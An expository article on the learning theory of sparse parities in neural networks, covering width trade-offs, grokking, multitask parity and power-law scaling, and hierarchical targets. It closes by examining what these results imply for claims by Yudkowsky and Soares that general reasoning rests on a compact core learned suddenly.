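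Edelman and colleagues prove that width can replace examples when the starting weights are sparse. They connect each hidden unit to s randomly chosen inputs with weight 1 and set its other starting weights to zero, although training can later change all of them. A unit whose s inputs include all k relevant ones has a much larger Fourier gap, because the majority vote that produces its first gradient involves s bits instead of n. It needs about s^(k−1) examples to detect the gap instead of n^(k−1). Such units are rarer when s is small, so the network must be wider. For n = 100 and k = 4, the trade-off is as follows, ignoring constants and logarithms:

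| Inputs per unit | Units that include all four relevant bits | Examples to detect the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 96% | 970,000 |
| 25 | 1 in 310 | 16,000 |
| 5 | 1 in 784,000 | 125 |

The full theorem for training with weight decay has an extra factor of about n² in the number of examples, which Edelman and colleagues say they could remove by ignoring small gradient entries.

A unit can also benefit from starting with only some of the relevant inputs, because they strengthen the signal for the missing ones even though they don't improve the network's predictions. If it starts with s of the k relevant inputs, its gradient has to identify only the remaining k − s. For n = 60 and k = 6, starting with two inputs per unit takes on the order of 100 units and 1,000 examples, while starting with four takes 10,000 units and 10 examples. These figures again ignore constants, and the theorem shows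 only that one gradient step creates a small part of the network that approximately computes the parity.

In about 200,000 training runs, Edelman and colleagues varied the width from 10 to 100,000 units and the number of training examples from 100 to a million. Wider networks succeeded more often, needed fewer examples and finished in fewer steps. In smaller tests, starting each unit with just two nonzero weights worked best. Extra data helped less reliably than extra width. At some widths it lowered the success rate or slowed training, though this effect disappeared in wider networks.

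In the earlier online experiments, by contrast, training time levelled off at large widths. The two results are compatible because online SGD can keep averaging new examples until even a typical unit detects S, so extra units mainly help in unlucky runs. With a fixed training set, more training does not average out the sampling error, and a typical unit may never detect S. A wider network is then more likely to include a few units whose starting weights give an unusually strong signal. Edelman and colleagues call this parallel search, but the network searches among starting points for the gradient, not among complete answers. Their proofs require sparse starting weights, although ordinary dense ones behaved similarly in the experiments.

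Some of this carried over to real data. On 16 classification tasks with tabular data, wide networks with sparse starting weights sometimes outperformed carefully tuned random forests, a standard method for such data. Edelman and colleagues describe these tests as preliminary.

A more recent analysis separates the size of the network that can compute a parity from the size needed to discover it. In *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories*, Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026) measure effective width, which counts units that behave almost identically as one. About k units are enough to compute a known parity, but to discover S from fresh examples, a network whose starting weights are not negative needs

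effective width × examples ≈ n^(k−1),

ignoring constants and logarithms. For n = 50 and k = 4, the product is 125,000, so a learner with 1,000 examples needs an effective width of about 125. The exponent is k − 1 because a unit that covers all but one of the relevant inputs can already detect the last one. The result applies to an idealised learner that receives noisy gradients and cannot change its hidden layer while every gradient entry reads zero.

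### Grokking on sparse parity

A network with a fixed training set can also memorise it. Singh and colleagues show that when the effective width is well below the number of examples, fitting the training set with the starting features requires very large output weights. When the effective width is closer to the number of examples, the output layer may be able to fit the training set before the hidden layer has learned S. The network then has perfect training accuracy but still performs at chance on new strings.

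In grokking, accuracy on new examples rises long after accuracy on the training set. Barak and colleagues had already observed this when they trained networks on small samples of a sparse parity. Edelman and colleagues found it near the limit of what the networks could learn. When the training set was only just large enough, the networks needed many more training steps to make up for the shortage of data. They also mention a 2023 study by Merrill and colleagues that examined competition between sparse and dense parts of the network as a possible mechanism for grokking.

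*Two Speeds of Learning* measures a network's features and its output layer, or readout, separately on sparse parity and other tasks. Based on these measurements, it disputes the first half of a common account, which holds that the features barely change at first, while the output layer fits the training data, and that the features then start to reorganise.

One of its measures projects the features onto random spaces with fewer dimensions and finds the smallest number of dimensions at which a linear rule can still separate the labels at least half the time. A lower number indicates better features. Another measure trains a new linear readout on the network's current features, using the same training examples, and compares its accuracy with the network's. If the new readout does better, the features contain useful information that the network is not yet using.

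According to the study, the features improve gradually and persistently before accuracy on new examples rises. The readout adapts faster and fits the training examples before the features are good enough to generalise. The network therefore starts to learn the rule before the late jump in accuracy. These measures can be used on other tasks because they do not require knowing S, but they cannot show which bits the features depend on.

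A delayed rise in accuracy can have causes other than the slow discovery of a general rule. The study re-examined an earlier report of grokking on images of handwritten digits and found that an unusual training set-up had made the features worse early in training. The delay came from this damage and a badly matched readout.

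## Many parities in one network: sudden skills and a smooth average

Each network described so far had one target to learn. A large language model learns many things at once, and its average loss tends to fall along a smooth, predictable curve even though some of its abilities seem to appear suddenly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) reproduced this combination in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* by training one network on 500 sparse parities.

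### Five hundred parities with control bits

In multitask sparse parity, each input has two parts. The first contains one control bit for each of the 500 tasks, and exactly one control bit is on. The second is a string of n = 100 random bits. Each task has its own set of k = 3 positions in that string, and the control bit that is on indicates which set determines the label. If control bit 2 is on and the set for task 2 is {5, 17, 60}, the label is x₅x₁₇x₆₀.

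Task j occurs with probability proportional to j^−1.4, so task 1 supplies about a third of all examples and task 500 about one in 17,000. A batch of 20,000 examples contains on average about 6,900 from task 1 and one from task 500.

Michaud and colleagues trained ReLU networks with one hidden layer on this mixture, using Adam. The loss on each task stayed on a plateau and then dropped. The drops came at different times, roughly in order of task frequency, and the average loss over all tasks fell smoothly. When they varied the width of the network or the number of training examples, each task again had a rough threshold below which the network did not learn it, while the average loss fell steadily.

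*Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* reports that, for 64 two-bit parities with unequal frequencies, the fall in the average loss was 22.6 times as broad as the fall in the loss on the median task.

### How abrupt steps add up to a power law

A short calculation shows where the smooth curve comes from. Let task j have probability

p_j = j^−(a+1) / Z,

where a is a positive constant and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose that the loss on a task is 1 until the network learns it and 0 afterwards, and that the network learns a task once it has seen c examples of it. After D examples in total, it has seen task j about D × p_j times. It has therefore learned the first m tasks, where

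m = (D / cZ)^(1/(a+1)).

The remaining loss is the total probability of the tasks it has not learned:

remaining loss = sum of p_j over all j > m ≈ m^−a / (aZ).

Substituting the first formula into the second gives a remaining loss proportional to D^(−a/(a+1)). This is a power law, even though each task's loss is always either 1 or 0.

For example, suppose that a = 1, that there are infinitely many tasks, and that the network learns task 1 after 1,000 examples. Task j is j² times rarer than task 1, so the network learns it after 1,000 × j² examples.

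| Examples | Tasks learned | Remaining loss | Next drop as a share of the remaining loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.39 | 39% |
| 100,000 | 10 | 0.058 | 9% |
| 10 million | 100 | 0.0060 | 1% |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | 0.00061 | 0.1% |

After the network has learned the first few tasks, every hundredfold increase in examples cuts the remaining loss to about a tenth. The loss curve looks smooth because each new task accounts for a smaller share of the remaining loss than the one before.

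Michaud and colleagues propose that language models learn in a similar way. In their quantization model, knowledge consists of separate pieces, called quanta, that a network either has or lacks, and how often each is needed for prediction follows a power law. If every piece takes up the same number of weights, a network with N weights can hold a number of pieces proportional to N, and its loss falls like N^−a.

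Even on the parities, the fit was only approximate. With a = 0.4, the calculation predicts that the loss falls like the number of training steps to the power −0.29, but the measured exponent was about −0.45. One reason is that a task ten times rarer took only about 6.5 times as long to learn, whereas the calculation assumes ten times. Correcting for that alone would change the predicted exponent only to about −0.35. The limited number of tasks probably contributes too, since the calculation assumes an endless supply and there were only 500.

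### Predicting when each skill appears

The quantization model assumes that the network learns each task abruptly. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, derive the abruptness from a simple model of training. The correct parity for each task is built into their model, which has to learn only how strongly to use it. This strength is the product of two adjustable numbers, which play the part of two layers of weights. The gradient for each number is proportional to the other, so a small strength grows exponentially until it approaches its target. If the target strength is 1, the strength of skill j at time t is

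1 / (1 + (1/s₀ − 1) × e^(−2ηp_j t)),

where s₀ is the starting strength and η the learning rate.

This is an S-shaped curve, and a smaller starting strength makes it look more abrupt. If s₀ is 0.001, the strength reaches 5 per cent in about 40 per cent of the time it takes to reach 95 per cent. If s₀ is one millionth, that share rises to about 65 per cent.

No two tasks share an example, so each skill follows its own curve. The frequency p_j appears only multiplied by t, so the curves have the same shape and differ only in how far they are stretched along the time axis. Skill j therefore takes j^(a+1) times as long to learn as skill 1. With a = 0.6, the second skill takes three times as long and the fifth takes 13 times as long.

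A real network must also find the relevant bits. Nam and colleagues account for this extra work by slowing their model down by a single factor. They trained a two-layer network on one parity with n = 32 and k = 3, and the model matched the network when this factor was 22. With the same factor, the model predicted roughly when each skill would appear in a network trained on five parities. Similar one-skill measurements suggested that the network needed about 800 examples and four hidden units for each skill, and these figures also held for five skills. In a Transformer trained with a = 0.9, the times at which skills appeared grew like j^1.9, as the model predicts.

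Once a skill had appeared, the real network took longer than the model to complete it. Nam and colleagues attribute this to several hidden units contributing to each parity, with some developing late. The factor of 22 was also measured rather than predicted. The model gives the relative timing of skills, but it does not explain how the network finds S.

### Components without control bits

In multitask parity, the control bits separate the skills. *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks* (Ren, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) proves that a network can learn components almost separately even when every component affects every label. The target function is a sum of many units, each responding to its own direction in a Gaussian input. The directions are perpendicular, and unit j has weight proportional to j^−β, with β above ½. Each unit's response has an information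 exponent above 2, so online SGD would plateau for a long time when learning any one unit alone.

The proof relies on small starting weights, because the network's hidden units hardly affect one another while their weights are small. Once a unit matches a component of the target, that component disappears from the error and stops attracting the other units. The network learns component j at a sharply defined time proportional to j^β, and the squared loss then drops by an amount proportional to j^−2β. Together, these drops make the total loss fall like t^−(2β−1)/β, or t^−0.75 when β = 0.8. In a simulation with 1,024 components and n = 2,048, the loss approached a smooth power law and then levelled off at a limit set by the network's width. The theorem requires the number of components to be at most a small power of n.

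A power law can also arise when components do interfere. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied networks in which many features share limited space. The loss fell with an exponent of about 1 regardless of the data's statistics, up to ten times faster than when the network learned the features one after another.

### What a smooth average leaves open

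A smooth average therefore does not show whether each ability developed gradually or abruptly. In the numerical example, suppose that the loss on task j instead decays gradually, shrinking by a factor of e (about 2.7) with every 1,000 × j² examples. The remaining loss is then 0.054 after 100,000 examples and 0.0054 after 10 million, compared with 0.058 and 0.0060 for abrupt learning. The exponent is the same because in both cases a task's frequency only stretches its curve in time. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) similarly concludes that a learning curve does not reveal the learning system's internal structure, because three different mechanisms produce curves of the same shape.

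Choosing between the two explanations requires finer measurements. These are easy to make on multitask parity, because the control bits sort the examples into tasks, but ordinary text has no such labels. Michaud and colleagues examined the loss on individual tokens (words or parts of words) in language models with between 19 million and 6.4 billion weights, not counting those that encode the tokens. On some tokens the loss dropped sharply at one model size, but more often it improved at several sizes. Each of those predictions might depend on several skills learned abruptly, but Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that a smooth process could be the simpler explanation, and that some of the sharp drops could be noise.

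They also tried to find separate skills by grouping tokens on which the model's gradients were similar. According to their theory, group size should be proportional to rank to the power −1.08, and they measured an exponent of about −1.24. This is weak support for the theory, because the same method gave −1.1 on multitask parity, where the true exponent was −1.4.

Other studies of language models do find abrupt changes under a smooth average. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) describes a version of BERT whose ability to use contexts of different lengths improved in a series of separate breakthroughs, while its loss on ordinary held-out text declined gradually. Even the loss on a single example can hide several breakthroughs, so *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* also splits each example's loss into components.

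A network may form an ability gradually even when the ability appears suddenly. On a single parity, the relevant weights grow throughout the plateau, and in Nam and colleagues' model, a skill's strength grows by a constant percentage per step from the beginning.

Whether internal growth looks gradual can depend on which quantity one plots. In Ren and colleagues' analysis, let x be the squared cosine of the angle between a hidden unit and the direction it will eventually match. When the target units compute the fourth Hermite polynomial, x follows the same kind of equation as the weights of the simplified PolyNet, x′ = Cx², while x is small. With n = 2,048, a typical x starts at about 0.05 per cent and has reached only about 5 per cent after 99 per cent of the time before the transition. A plot of x looks almost as abrupt as the loss, but 1/x falls in a straight line from the start.

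### When tasks depend on one another

The calculation above assumes that each example involves one task and that learning one task does not affect the others. The second assumption can fail even for unrelated tasks. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a network with Adam on two independent parities, one appearing a tenth as often as the other. The rarer parity took only about twice as long to learn, and rapid progress on it began just after the network had finished learning the common one.

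They explain this with a simpler optimiser that, like sign SGD, uses only the sign of each gradient entry. At first the common task has a much larger gradient and determines nearly every sign. Once the network has learned the common task, that task's gradient almost vanishes, and the rare task determines the signs instead. The steps stay the same size, so the rare task then progresses at full speed. Under plain SGD in the same simplified model, the delay grew roughly in proportion to rarity. Michaud and colleagues also used Adam, which may partly explain why their rare tasks took less time than predicted.

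Tasks can also share a skill. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* includes an experiment with 32 tasks, each combining its own parity with one that all the tasks share. In 0/1 notation, the label is 0 only if both parities are 1. A network that has learned only a task's own parity can predict the label with certainty when that parity is 0, but when it is 1, the two labels are equally likely. Its average loss is half a bit, compared with about 0.81 bits for a network that has learned only how often each label occurs. On one task, the loss paused near half a bit and fell again when the network learned the shared parity.

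A shared skill helps on every task that uses it, so the network receives a stronger signal for it than for any one of those tasks. But if the skill is hard to learn, it can delay all of them and then make their losses drop together. The average loss is smooth only if these drops are spread out. In the numerical example, suppose that every task from the 11th onwards also needs one shared skill, which the network acquires only after 10 million examples, and that the tasks give no partial credit. After the tenth task, the loss stays at 0.058 until the network acquires the skill. If the network has meanwhile learned the other parts of tasks 11 to 100 on schedule, it then completes all 90 at once, and the loss falls to 0.0060 in a single step.

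The data can also determine whether a network builds on a shared skill. In another experiment in the same paper, networks learned the simpler "parent" tasks first when the composite "child" tasks were only 1.1 times as frequent as the parents. When the child tasks were five times as frequent, the networks learned most of the child tasks first, apparently directly. The order in which abilities appear is therefore uncertain evidence of which ones depend on which. *Coupled Scaling* (2026) adds that an observed order can reflect differences in the learning system and in how experimenters measure success.

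When a task builds on other tasks, making it a larger share of the training data can make it less likely to be learned. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) used four separate four-bit parities with n = 64 and a composite task whose label is the parity of all 16 relevant bits. When the five tasks were equally common, 27 of 40 networks with two hidden layers learned the composite task within two billion examples. When the composite task made up all of the training data, none of 40 did.

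## Deep hierarchies: targets built from parts of parts

The 16-bit composite task had only two levels: four short parities and their product. Useful algorithms often have many more. Long multiplication, for example, combines single-digit products into rows and then adds the rows, and each addition is a series of smaller steps. The merged-staircase theorem and the leap conjecture are of little use for such targets because they fix the number of relevant variables. The 2021 staircase theorem is also of little use because it lets a monomial grow by only one variable at a time. Several results from 2026 allow more levels or more relevant variables. They differ mainly in where the learner gets a signal for the lower levels.

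### Multiplying monomials that the learner already has

*Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks* studies targets whose monomials a learner can build from one another. The learner starts with the n single bits, whether or not the target contains them. In each round, it forms every product of up to D monomials it already has and keeps the products that appear in the target. If this yields all the target's monomials, the target is a hierarchical staircase function with local degree D. Its depth is one more than the number of rounds.

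For example, suppose that eight of 100 input bits are relevant. A learner can build the parity of those eight bits from pairs if the target also contains six shorter terms:

z₁z₂ + z₃z₄ + z₅z₆ + z₇z₈ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ + z₅z₆z₇z₈ + z₁z₂z₃z₄z₅z₆z₇z₈.

In the first round, the learner tries 4,950 pairs of bits and keeps four. It now has 104 monomials, which make 5,356 pairs, and two of these give the four-bit terms. In the last round it tries 5,565 pairs and finds the eight-bit parity. It tries 15,871 products in total, whereas there are 186 billion possible sets of eight bits. Each example has one label, the sum of all seven terms, so the learner must separate the terms by their correlations with that sum. Training with written steps would instead show it the values of the pairs separately.

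With D = 2, the target needs all six shorter terms. Without z₇z₈, for instance, the learner can't form z₅z₆z₇z₈ by multiplying two monomials that it has. Removing whole levels raises the cost steeply:

| Shorter terms in the target | Leap | Local degree | Products of that many bits, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four pairs and two four-bit terms | 2 | 2 | 4,950 |
| Four pairs only | 2 | 4 | 3.9 million |
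| Two four-bit terms only | 4 | 4 | 3.9 million |
| None | 8 | 8 | 186 billion |

Removing only the four-bit terms leaves the leap at 2, because the leap counts only variables that are still unknown, and the pairs still reveal every variable. But the local degree rises to 4, because it counts all the pieces that go into a product, and the learner must now combine four pairs at once.

This is also the main difference from merged staircases, which can multiply any number of known variables in one step. For example, a merged staircase can contain all n single bits and the product of some hidden half of them. The single bits don't indicate which half to multiply, so learning the product amounts to learning a parity of n/2 bits. Limiting D excludes this case. Conversely, the eight-bit example is not a merged staircase, because its first pair introduces two variables together. Monomials can also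 grow much faster in a hierarchy. With D = 2, their length can double in every round, so ten rounds are enough for a product of 1,024 bits.

Some familiar functions have this structure without anyone adding terms to help the learner. One is memory lookup, in which the input consists of k address bits and 2ᵏ data bits, and the output is the data bit at the given address. With one address bit a and data bits y₁ and y₂, the function is

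½y₁ + ½y₂ + ½ay₁ − ½ay₂.

The lookup function with k address bits has 4ᵏ monomials with coefficients of ±2⁻ᵏ, and each monomial is a data bit multiplied by a subset of the address bits. The learner can add those address bits one at a time, so the local degree is 2, and lookup also meets the original 2021 definition of a staircase. Decision trees that test each input at most once also have a local degree of 2.

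### Training one weight at a time

*Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks* proves that, for any fixed D, a deep network can learn hierarchical staircase functions from final labels alone. The network's size, the number of examples and the running time grow polynomially with n, the depth, the number of monomials and the inverse of the smallest coefficient.

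The training procedure has little in common with ordinary SGD. Each layer receives the input bits and the features that the previous layer kept, and computes every product of up to D of them. The only trainable parameters are the weights, one per product. Starting from zero, gradient descent adjusts the weights one at a time to make the weighted sum of the products match the label. The algorithm then resets small weights to zero, passes the remaining products to the next layer, and does not train the finished layer again.

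Because different monomials are uncorrelated, each weight settles near the value that reproduces its own monomial's coefficient, and products absent from the target get almost no weight. The fixed order also removes duplicates. In the eight-bit example, the second layer can obtain z₁z₂ either as a stored feature or by multiplying z₁ by z₂. Whichever weight comes first in the order fits the whole term, leaving no error for the other to correct. Otherwise, duplicates would produce more duplicates in every layer and soon fill the network.

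The guarantee is polynomial but far from practical. The paper's main example, the deep quadratic function, contains products of disjoint pairs of bits, products of two such pairs, and so on up to the product of all n bits. For this function, the theorem's bound on the number of examples grows roughly as n¹⁰, times logarithmic factors. When n = 64, the bound is about 3 × 10²¹ with the logarithmic factors but without constants, which is more than the 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible inputs.

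The paper also proves that a network with a fixed number of layers cannot approximate deep quadratic functions when n is large, if its units are smooth and its weights are limited in size. Such a network is close to a polynomial of degree well below √n, but at least a third of the target's squared size lies in monomials of higher degree. The limit on the weights is necessary because a single sine-wave unit can compute the parity of n bits with a weight vector of length about 1.57√n. The theorem allows only a very small power of n. A deep network avoids large weights because each unit combines just two features. The theorem does not cover ReLU units, which are not smooth.

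### Separate labels for the simpler concepts

A target without useful lower terms can still be learned if the training data includes labels for its parts. *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models* (Daniely, 2026) considers examples that each carry many yes-or-no labels. For a photograph, these might record whether it contains a curved line, a wheel or a car. Labels at the first level are simple functions of the input, and labels at each later level are simple functions of lower ones. "Simple" means the sign of a polynomial of degree at most K with coefficients of limited size, which includes every function of K bits. The learner doesn't know which level each label belongs to, but it gets every label for every example.

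The eight-bit parity fits this scheme with K = 2 if each example has separate labels for the four pairs, the two four-bit products and the final answer. The final label can then be the parity with no shorter terms added.

Daniely trains a residual network, in which each block of layers adds a correction to the previous block's predictions. Half of each block's weights are random and fixed. Gradient descent trains the other half from zero, one block at a time. This makes each stage a convex problem, with no poor local minima to get stuck in. The loss is unusual because it becomes infinite when a prediction has the wrong sign or exceeds 1 in size. The method is closer to ordinary training than fitting one weight at a time, but it is not ordinary SGD, and it needs someone to supply intermediate signals.

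Each level needs many blocks because the network's outputs must be close to the true labels, not just have the correct sign. If the network outputs 0.5 for a label whose true value is 1, later labels that depend on it may come out wrong. Further blocks move the output closer to the true value. The proof uses the function 1.5x − 0.5x³, which, applied repeatedly, would turn 0.5 into 0.69, then 0.87, then 0.98. The guaranteed progress per block is much smaller than this. For products of two labels and a million examples, the theorem requires about 1,400 blocks per level.

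When K is fixed, the number of examples, network size and training time are polynomial in the number of inputs, the number of labels, the size of the coefficients and the inverse of the desired error. The hierarchy can have polynomially many levels, so the theorem covers any circuit of polynomial size if the labels include every gate's output. The theorem of Wies and colleagues about written steps also covers circuits of polynomial size, but their network receives the steps in order, while Daniely's has to learn the order.

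Daniely suggests that people provide labels of this kind when they teach, and that the internet contains so many, from very simple to very complex, that they probably form a hierarchy. To make this precise, Daniely models a teacher as a circuit with several levels of internal bits. The teacher can't report these bits directly, so the labels at each level are majority votes over k randomly chosen bits, some with their signs reversed. Enough of these labels will almost certainly form a learnable hierarchy. If each level has 100 bits, k = 3 and all 2¹⁰⁰ inputs are possible, this requires more than about 60,000 labels per level, ignoring logarithmic factors.

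This model assumes that the labels sample every level of the circuit at random, and that assumption is the part of the argument that most needs evidence. Daniely proposes testing on real data whether labels form a hierarchy, and calls the requirement that every example carry all its labels "extremely strong supervision". In practice, each example usually has only one of its positive labels. Proving that gradient-based training of a network succeeds in that case is still an open problem.

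### Hidden levels that leave a trace in the label

*Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (Ren, Dandi and colleagues, 2026) needs no labels for the intermediate levels. Its data comes from random hierarchy models, which Cagnetta and co-authors introduced in 2024 and which resemble a simple grammar. A rule replaces the label, a single symbol, with s new symbols. Further rules replace each of those with s symbols, and so on for L levels. Every symbol has m possible replacements, and no two symbols at the same level share one. The learner sees only the label and the final string, which has sᴸ symbols.

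The learner can still group strings that come from the same hidden symbol. Suppose ab and ba are replacements for a hidden symbol P, while aa and bb are replacements for Q. The first two letters depend on the label only through the hidden symbol, so ab and ba must imply the same label probabilities. For instance, the label might be "yes" in 70 per cent of strings that start with ab or ba, and in 40 per cent of those that start with aa or bb. A layer that learns to predict the label from the first two letters will then give ab and ba the same output. The next layer can use this output to represent P and repeat the process one level higher.

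Ren and colleagues prove that this takes on the order of mᴸ examples, apart from smaller factors. Cagnetta and colleagues had conjectured that rate for deep networks and a rate of m to the power sᴸ for shallow ones. With m = 4, s = 2 and L = 3, the formulas give 64 examples for deep networks and 65,536 for shallow ones.

The proof assumes that different hidden symbols always lead to noticeably different predictions of the label. Parity shows why this assumption is needed. Suppose +1 can be replaced by (+1, +1) or (−1, −1), and −1 by (+1, −1) or (−1, +1). After L levels, these rules produce a random string of 2ᴸ bits whose parity is the label. The grammar is tiny and perfectly hierarchical, but when L is at least 2, the first pair of bits is independent of the label and gives the lowest layer no signal to learn from. Ren and colleagues prove that for one range of settings, rules drawn at random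 almost always satisfy their assumption. Whether the hidden levels are learnable therefore depends on the grammar's specific rules as well as its shape.

Their network's architecture groups symbols into blocks of s and applies the same weights at every position. Gradient descent trains one layer at a time, from the lowest up, on ordinary pairs of inputs and labels. Training each layer is again a convex problem, because the layer's nonlinear part is random and fixed.

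Tabanelli, Dandi and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning of Compositional Targets with Hierarchical Spectral Methods*, also derive the intermediate signal from the final label, but without gradient training. In their simplest case, the target computes n^ε quadratic functions of n Gaussian inputs and then a quadratic function of the results. With n = 100 and ε = ½, there are ten intermediate features. A method with fixed features needs about n⁴ examples, or 100 million, because the whole target has degree 4. Finding the intermediate features first should reduce this to about n^(2+ε), or 100,000.

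To find the features, the method averages products of quadratic terms in the inputs, weighted by the label, and arranges these averages in a large matrix. It uses the matrix's leading eigenvectors, the directions in which the matrix acts most strongly, as estimates of the features. Tabanelli and colleagues prove bounds on parts of this calculation for ε between 0 and ⅓, but it remains a conjecture that the eigenvectors recover the features. In experiments with 80 to 140 inputs and ε = ½, the error changed near the predicted number of examples. The evidence for the saving is therefore weaker here than for random hierarchy models. The target also has only a few levels.

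### A layer that is useless by itself

All four methods complete one layer before they start the next, so each layer must find a signal without help from later ones. Ren and colleagues list three conditions that they describe as sufficient but not necessary for this to work: the label correlates with the lower-level parts, a layer can fit that signal without distortion from the higher levels, and the resulting features are distinct enough for the next layer to use. They also mention a case studied by Allen-Zhu and Li in which the higher levels cause distortion and training one layer at a time fails.

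Ordinary SGD updates all the layers together. Barak and colleagues' network of squaring units learned a parity of four bits this way, but it would fail if the first layer trained alone with the correlation loss. The square of a weighted sum contains no monomial of more than two bits, so the first layer's average gradient would be exactly zero, whatever its weights.

The second layer changes the gradient that reaches the first. Let p and q be the outputs of two first-layer units, and suppose a second-layer unit computes (p + q)², which contains the term 2pq. If q already includes a little of x₃x₄, adding some x₁x₂ to p adds some x₁x₂x₃x₄ to the output. The gradient therefore pushes p towards x₁x₂, and as p gains more of x₁x₂, the gradient pushes q harder towards x₃x₄. The small initial amounts come from the random starting weights. The network trains only on inputs and final labels, and the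 signal for learning each pair comes from the other, partly learned pair.

Barak and colleagues present this as a counterexample to a principle from Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2019), that deep networks work only if shallow ones already do fairly well. It shows that joint training can succeed even when a layer is not useful by itself. Even after training, a linear readout fitted to the first layer by least squares would give zero weight to x₁x₂ and x₃x₄, both of which the network needs. This kind of test can therefore miss an essential part of an algorithm.

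The counterexample depends on the choice of unit as well as the target. A single layer of ReLU units can learn the same parity, because the slope of a ReLU contains longer monomials. The counterexample also involves only four relevant bits, and joint training does not remove the difficulty of learning a long parity. For a bare eight-bit parity among 100 inputs, a deep network that learns from noisy averages still has to distinguish among 186 billion possible sets. Joint training could help more with targets that have many levels, and Daniely expects it to use data more efficiently, since later layers could start using a feature as soon as it was good enough. Allen-Zhu and Li proved in 2023 that deep residual networks can learn one class of many-level targets when the lower layers keep training alongside the higher ones, but, as Ren and colleagues point out, their result relies on a highly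 specialised algorithm.

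## What the results imply for a compact general reasoning algorithm

Some writers on the risks of advanced AI believe that general reasoning also rests on a short rule, or at least a small set of principles. They expect AI systems to gain abilities quickly once training finds this rule. The results on leaps count mainly against a stronger version of this belief, in which no part of the rule is useful alone.

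### What Yudkowsky and Soares claim

*AGI Ruin* (2022), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI-risk non-profit, lists reasons to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) to be lethal. In it, Eliezer Yudkowsky claims that a "relatively simple core structure" explains why complicated cognitive machines work. He thinks this structure is why general intelligence exists at all, rather than only many unrelated special-purpose solutions, and why human minds, which evolved for other purposes, could get people to the Moon.

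Yudkowsky thinks ordinary training pushes a system towards this structure, because a system that updates its beliefs badly makes bad predictions, which raise the loss, and gradient descent corrects the fault. He also expects fast gains in capability, citing human history as a precedent. Farming came some 40,000 years into a 50,000-year rise, and advanced technology then followed within a period that was very short by the standards of natural selection.

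Nate Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), gives a similar account. He compares good capabilities to an attractor well, which can be reached from many starting points. AI systems can learn the same lessons about accurate thinking from many different training tasks, and a simple logical structure underlies those lessons, much as the laws of arithmetic underlie facts about bags of apples. He expects a "sharp left turn" at some point, when AI systems start to work really well in domains far beyond their training. He notes that humans, with their machines, sharply changed the trends in animal records for airspeed, altitude and cargo capacity. He does not mean that AI systems will redesign themselves, since humans outstripped other animals without being able to redesign their own minds.

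MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* predicts that AGI capable of science and engineering will probably outperform humans by a wide margin "immediately (or very quickly)" once anyone can build it.

These claims allow the core to be learned in parts. A compact core can have parts that each improve predictions, as a staircase function does, and both writers describe something closer to a staircase than to a parity. If the loss can correct a faulty way of updating beliefs, then a partly correct way must already lower the loss, which a partly correct guess at a parity does not do. An attractor well has sloping sides, whereas the loss for a long parity is roughly flat except near the solution. Soares also says that a system needn't fall far into the well to do impressive things, since humans "aren't all that lawful in an absolute sense".

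Their main precedent, human evolution, suggests the same. Natural selection works through small inherited changes and has no foresight. If the core of human reasoning had been useless until its last part was in place, it's hard to see how evolution could have produced it.

### An inseparable core would stay out of reach

The stronger claim is still worth testing because it is the simplest explanation for a sudden gain. Suppose general reasoning depends on ten parts, a learner must pick them out of 1,000 candidate features, and any nine of them are no more useful than none. This corresponds to a parity problem with n = 1,000 and k = 10.

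This core is compact, since there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose ten features from 1,000 and 78 bits are enough to identify the right ones. A hundred random examples would almost certainly contain enough information to rule out every other choice. The core would also fit easily into a network. *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018) points out that a network can express any Boolean function a program computes, with a size that grows only as the square of the program's running time.

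But the leap is 10, and the leap conjecture gives a training time of about

n^(L−1) = 1,000⁹ = 10²⁷ steps.

At a billion steps per second, that would take 32 billion years, more than twice the age of the universe. In practice the plateau would never end, so training would not reach a point where the core suddenly appears.

So if gradient descent finds a core of general reasoning, the leaps in that core must have been small for that learner and that data. How small they had to be depends on the number of candidate features and the length of training. The values in the table are for a run of 10¹³ steps with one new example per step, ignoring constant factors.

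| Candidate features | Largest leap within the run | Steps for that leap | Steps for the next larger leap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7 | 10¹² | 10¹⁴ |
| 1,000 | 5 | 10¹² | 10¹⁵ |
| 1,000,000 | 3 | 10¹² | 10¹⁸ |

A long plateau with a sudden end requires a leap close to the largest that can be learned within the run. With 1,000 features, a leap of 5 takes a tenth of the run. A leap of 3 takes a millionth of that time, so nobody would notice the delay, and a leap of 6 takes a hundred runs. Training is therefore very slow but eventually successful for only a narrow range of leaps.

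However, the limit rises as training runs grow. With a run a hundred times longer, a model could learn a leap of 6. Several generations of models might therefore show no sign of an ability that the next one acquires, even if the core and the data had not changed. The calculation makes an indivisible core of ten parts implausible, but an indivisible step of five or six remains possible.

### Pieces that pay for themselves

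Parity is hard for gradient descent because it has no incremental path. One possible generalisation is that gradient descent can learn an algorithm only if it breaks down into simpler pieces, each of which is easy enough to find and lowers the loss.

Leap complexity formalizes part of this idea for targets that depend on a few independent inputs. Abbe and colleagues describe the result as a kind of adaptive curriculum, because the features that a network learns first make more complex ones easier to learn. But requiring each piece to lower the loss by itself is slightly too strict. Barak and colleagues' network of squaring units learned two pairs of bits that were each useless alone for predicting the label. It could learn them because the gradient for each pair depended on the other pair. Each piece must still change the gradient in a helpful direction.

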